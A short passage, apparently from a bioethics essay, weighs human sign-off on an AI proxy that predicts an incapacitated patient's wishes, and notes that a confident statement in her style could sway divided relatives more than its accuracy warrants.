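Some of Sim and colleagues' participants wanted a human to sign off on the proxy's decisions. That works well for Joan, who can read a draft and reject it. For S, the people signing off would be the husband and parents who already disagree, and a confident statement in her style might sway them more than its accuracy justifies. Earp and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest the model should report how uncertain it is. Doctors can't reverse a decision to stop feeding her once she has died, but they can continue for another week while the family looks for something she wrote. That may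 be a week of treatment she would have refused.
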